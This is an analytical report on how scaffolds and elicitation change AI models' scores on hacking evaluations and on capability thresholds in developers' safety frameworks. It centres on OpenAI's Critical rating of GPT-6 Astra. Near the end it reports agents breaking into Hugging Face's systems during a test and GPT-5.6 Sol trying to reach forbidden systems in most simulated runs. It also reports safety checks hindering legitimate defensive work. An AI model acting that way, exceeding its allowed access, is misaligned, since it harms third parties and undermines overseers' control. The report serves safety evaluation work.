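Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on general tasks such as web research and reading files, not hacking. He predicted in advance that the more capable models would have smaller gaps between their scores in the best and worst scaffolds. This was mostly right on the easier tasks, where the gap was 23 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4 for GPT-5.5.

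The prediction failed on the harder tasks. A software defect had spoiled many of the Claude runs, and once Starace excluded these, Opus had a gap of 28 points, the largest of any model. With the spoiled runs counted as wrong answers, its gap was 14 points, below Haiku's 20. The 28 points also don't measure the effect of planning alone, because the scaffold in which Opus did worst had a different web tool from the other two. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only six points on the same tasks, so a strong model doesn't necessarily have a large gap.

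The difficulty of the task probably explains much of the disagreement. A scaffold makes little difference when the model can't do the task, as with Haiku in the CTF, or when the task is so easy that any setup works. Every setup Lovelace and colleagues tested solved the easiest practice machine, so they had to compare the agents' efficiency on it instead. As models improve, differences between scaffolds should shrink on old tests and appear on harder ones. An evaluator who sees no difference between two scaffolds on an easy CTF can't assume they would be equally good for a long attack on a network.

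### Ability that appears after release

A model's weights, the numbers set in training, can stay the same while the software around it improves. Luo and colleagues recorded Gemini 3 Pro breaking into a server running Langflow through a serious flaw that became public in April 2025. The model's training data ended that January, so it couldn't have learned about the flaw in training, and it had no web search. It succeeded because Metasploit had since gained an exploit for the flaw, which the model found and used.

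The model could already recognise the program, search for a suitable exploit and set it up, but the knowledge was in Metasploit, so it would be misleading to describe this as hidden knowledge coming to light. Each exploit added to Metasploit gives the model another to choose from, even if nobody changes the model or the scaffold.

Better elicitation can also raise scores without adding outside knowledge of this kind. Starace cites a study of programming tasks in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. However, the first serious effort may bring the largest gain, and later ones much smaller gains. None of these comparisons tracks one model through several years of new scaffolds, so they are better evidence that scores can rise after release than that they keep rising.

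Haiku 3.5 shows how misleading an early test can be. In the university CTF, it never solved more than three of 17 challenges with any scaffold or budget. Singer and colleagues report that with Incalmo, the same model succeeded on most of the practice networks, where Sonnet 4 with an ordinary terminal had almost always failed. The tasks were different, and Incalmo's expert-written software carried out much of the work, but the CTF score was no indication that Haiku 3.5 could direct an attack across dozens of machines.

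## What do these gaps mean for capability thresholds?

Several developers test their models before release and use capability thresholds to decide which protections each model needs. These thresholds are the levels of dangerous ability at which the developers have committed to add protections. If the test setup hides part of a model's ability, a developer may treat a model above a threshold as though it were below it.

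### What the thresholds cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

A model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it can use tools to find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and models that reach Critical also need them during development.

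Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold, which concerns uplift. A model reaches it if its help with high-impact cyberattacks leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The framework doesn't specify how much help is enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. None of these is specific to hacking. Anthropic addresses risks outside the policy through other measures, including its usage policy.

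| Threshold | Help to people or autonomous action? | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Mostly autonomous action | Highest settings, best available scaffolds, almost no refusals |
| OpenAI, Critical | Autonomous action | The same |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help to people, including help with carrying out an attack | "Appropriate" scaffolding, computing power and other aids |
| Anthropic | No threshold specific to hacking | No fixed tests; the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety |

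Testing a model against a threshold for autonomous action requires letting it carry out the attack itself, without human steering. For an uplift threshold, evaluators have to consider every way an attacker might use the model, from asking for advice in a chat window to launching an agent and leaving it alone. A sensible attacker could achieve at least the score the agent gets on its own, because they can choose not to interfere.

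A low score for an agent working alone doesn't rule out uplift, though. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) distinguishes uplift from autonomous attacks but measures uplift with agents working alone on CTFs. The agents tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they rarely recovered from errors. A person might have helped them recover, but the test couldn't measure this.

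OpenAI's High threshold has a similar weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that models could greatly strengthen human attackers before they automate anything. The controlled penetration test supports this, since most people who steered an agent got into internal networks that the agent alone didn't reach. OpenAI could still count such a model as High, because the framework presents automation as one way of removing bottlenecks, but the wording doesn't require OpenAI to do so.

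### Why a success tells more than a failure

A successful attack shows that a model can break into a system under at least one set of conditions, but a failure could be due to the model, the scaffold, the budget or the person relaying the commands. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use.

A failure is still evidence, and it counts for more when the test is good. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain ability. A human relay test would reveal the ability 40% of the time if the model has it, and a tuned agent would reveal it 90% of the time. Either test has a 2% chance of a false success, for example because the model remembers a published solution. After a failed relay test, the probability that the model has the ability is

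(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 38%

| Test | Probability of the ability after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human relay | 95% | 38% |
| Tuned agent | 98% | 9% |

Better elicitation hardly changes what a success means, but it makes a failure much more reassuring.

False successes do happen. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. On one task, however, it failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that instead.

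OpenAI suspected that familiarity with old vulnerabilities had inflated the score, so it built a second test from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days.

### One model on both sides of a line

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 50% of 50 hacking tasks, so a model crosses it by solving at least 26. The developer tests the same model in three ways, with these invented results.

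| Setup | Tasks solved | Score | Crosses the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human relay | 15 | 30% | No |
| Basic agent | 21 | 42% | No |
| Tuned agent | 28 | 56% | Yes |

Only the tuned agent crosses the capability threshold. To reach the right decision, a developer would have needed a safety margin of more than 20 percentage points with only the relay result, or more than eight with only the basic agent's result. Of the 26-point gap between the relay and the tuned agent, 12 points come from replacing the person with software and 14 from tuning, so removing the relay alone would still have left the model below the threshold.

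The two weaker tests might have been enough if the developer had combined them. If the relay and the basic agent solved ten of the same tasks, they solved 15 + 21 − 10 = 26 different tasks between them, or 52%. Each success shows something the model can do, so the five tasks that only the relay run solved should count too. Combining the results gives the model two tries at each task, but an attacker can also try twice.

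### Why a fixed margin is fragile

Adding 21 points to the relay score and comparing the total with the threshold works for the model in the example, called A here, but not for two other invented models with different elicitation gaps.

| Model | Relay score | Relay score plus 21 points | Tuned agent's score | Result of using the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 51% | 56% | Correctly over the threshold |
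| B | 34% | 55% | 40% | Needlessly restricted |
| C | 24% | 45% | 60% | Missed |

Real gaps vary about as much. On Starace's harder tasks, the gap was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and six points for GPT-5.5, so a 20-point margin would have been too small for Claude Opus 4.7 and far too large for GPT-5.5.

Whether a model crosses a capability threshold also depends on the task set. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones, or 86 of 226 overall (38%). In a separate set of long attack scenarios, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. Astra would be above a 50% threshold on some of these sets and below it on others. The difficulty labels are only predictions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard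 challenges (17%) than on Easy ones (14%).

Averaging different tests into one score doesn't solve the problem. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at about 0.25, where 1 is perfect, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.88. He concluded that his results didn't support using such a score to decide whether to release a model. His tests measured safety behaviour, so hacking scores may be more reliable, but that isn't a safe assumption.

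A margin that is large enough at release can later become too small, because new tools, such as the Metasploit exploit that Gemini 3 Pro used, can raise a model's score. A developer can repeat the test when better tools appear, but only if it notices them.

Developers have mostly avoided giving a number. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed existing safeguards to stay in place if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Google sets alert thresholds that a model should trigger before it can reach the real threshold between two assessments, and adjusts them if progress is faster than expected. Google also acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own evaluators do.

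OpenAI took a simpler approach after its models' scores on CTFs rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. The company said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. This removes the need to guess a margin below High, but it doesn't help with the decision about Critical.

In the university CTF, an agent's attempts at all 17 challenges with Sonnet 4.5 cost less than $100. At that price, it usually makes more sense to run the whole test with a good agent than to correct a weak test afterwards. A developer who has only relay results could estimate the gap for each new model by also running a sample of tasks with a tuned agent. The sample should include long tasks, because small losses from relaying add up over them.

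Comparisons between models may remain more reliable than scores when the scaffold changes. Starace cites Ndzomga (2026), a study of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which exact scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed but the rank order stayed stable. A developer could therefore compare a new model with a thoroughly tested older one. If the new model does better in the same weak setup, the older model's safety rating is no longer good evidence about the new one.

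### Models that nobody can withdraw

A developer who offers a model online can make it refuse more requests, add monitoring, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and run it without these controls. Google's framework warns that people with access to the weights may also be able to remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

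This affects a large share of use. Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, showing that open models accounted for about a third of its tokens in late 2025.

Before publishing weights, a developer needs to estimate what people could do with the model for as long as it remains useful, including with scaffolds that don't exist yet. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should also fine-tune (further train) such a model, because attackers could do the same. A human relay test is especially unsuitable here because it leaves out direct execution and fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do.

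A developer could reduce the uncertainty by first offering the model online for several months and watching what outsiders do with it. If someone builds a much better scaffold in that time, the developer can still keep the weights private. The delay is less useful if equally capable open models already exist, because withholding one more would do little to limit attackers. Google considers whether such models exist, and it may also release the weights of a model that has reached a threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

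### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said that preliminary results meant it "cannot rule out" this level. Before it had a final finding, OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring.

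These precautions delayed work and took additional computing power. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold. The company estimated that its monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watched.

OpenAI settled on Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. Because OpenAI acted when it couldn't rule out the higher level, it didn't have to choose a margin in percentage points. It still had to judge when the evidence was strong enough to raise that possibility.

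In the expert tests behind the final rating, the experts could only supervise for safety and validate results. They could not offer knowledge or ideas, or influence the direction of the research. In most research of this kind, according to the system card, a person directs the agent, suggests where to look and steers it away from dead ends. Astra ran in OpenAI's standard Codex scaffold at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents working on parts of the task.

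Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

The browser test would have counted as a failure under a 24-hour limit instead of the longer one used. Because the rules barred steering, the successes are much better evidence that a model meets a threshold requiring it to work "without human intervention". The request to switch to the official version did steer Astra slightly by correcting the target, but it didn't tell Astra how to attack the browser.

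A person relaying the model's commands could hardly have run this test. Working at a third of the speed, they could have needed as many as 15 eight-hour days to get through a single agent's 41 hours of work, and they would also have had to keep up with up to 64 subagents.

Irregular's test results were less alarming. Astra found several zero-days in real products but had no success against fully hardened targets. It also found a way to run its own code inside a common browser, but the browser's sandbox, an important layer of protection, was switched off. According to the system card, Irregular worked without public internet access. The targets also differed, so the two sets of results don't show how much OpenAI's setup added.

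OpenAI was right to give its own successes more weight than Irregular's failures, because the failures don't negate them. It is less clear that the evidence meets the full definition of Critical, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI describes expert tests on only two. The framework lets OpenAI make a holistic judgement, which here led to the more cautious rating.

The framework also says that OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused part of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. A partial pause is easier to defend while a rating is provisional than once it is final. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework.

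### Objections to testing for the maximum

Few attackers can run dozens of subagents for 41 hours, so a rating based on such a test may exaggerate what most attackers could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies specify the attacker in each threat scenario. An evaluator could then report separate scores for a criminal with $100 and a government with $1 million.

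But one well-funded attacker may be enough to cause severe harm, and a good scaffold doesn't have to take long to build. Starace notes that METR spent only two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two models. Once somebody has built a scaffold, others can download it, as attackers did with ARTEX. Attacks also get cheaper with each new model. Irregular estimated that a successful attack with Astra cost about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

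A score on an undefended practice network can also overstate success against real organisations, where someone may notice the attack and respond. Irregular's results support this. Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion tasks, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%. The best solution is for evaluators to add active defenders to the test. Until they do, they should present the score as ability against undefended networks, which still matters because many real organisations don't monitor theirs.

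Strong elicitation can itself cause harm. During an OpenAI hacking test in 2026, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a simulation with similar opportunities. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

An evaluator might prefer a human relay for this reason, but people approve many dangerous commands, so cutting the test off from the internet is a better precaution. Isolation also removes access to web search and new tools, so a failure in an isolated test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

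The objection with the clearest harm today is that restrictions hinder defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. At first it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Defenders outside that group had to work without those abilities, while attackers could keep using other models.

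Better elicitation can help developers avoid needless restrictions. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would do five times as much harm as needlessly restricting a safe one. Restricting the model is worthwhile if the probability that it is dangerous is above 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%. In the earlier example, a failed relay test left a 38% chance that the model had the ability, so the developer should restrict it. A failed test with a tuned agent left only a 9% chance, so the developer could release the model to defenders without the extra restrictions.
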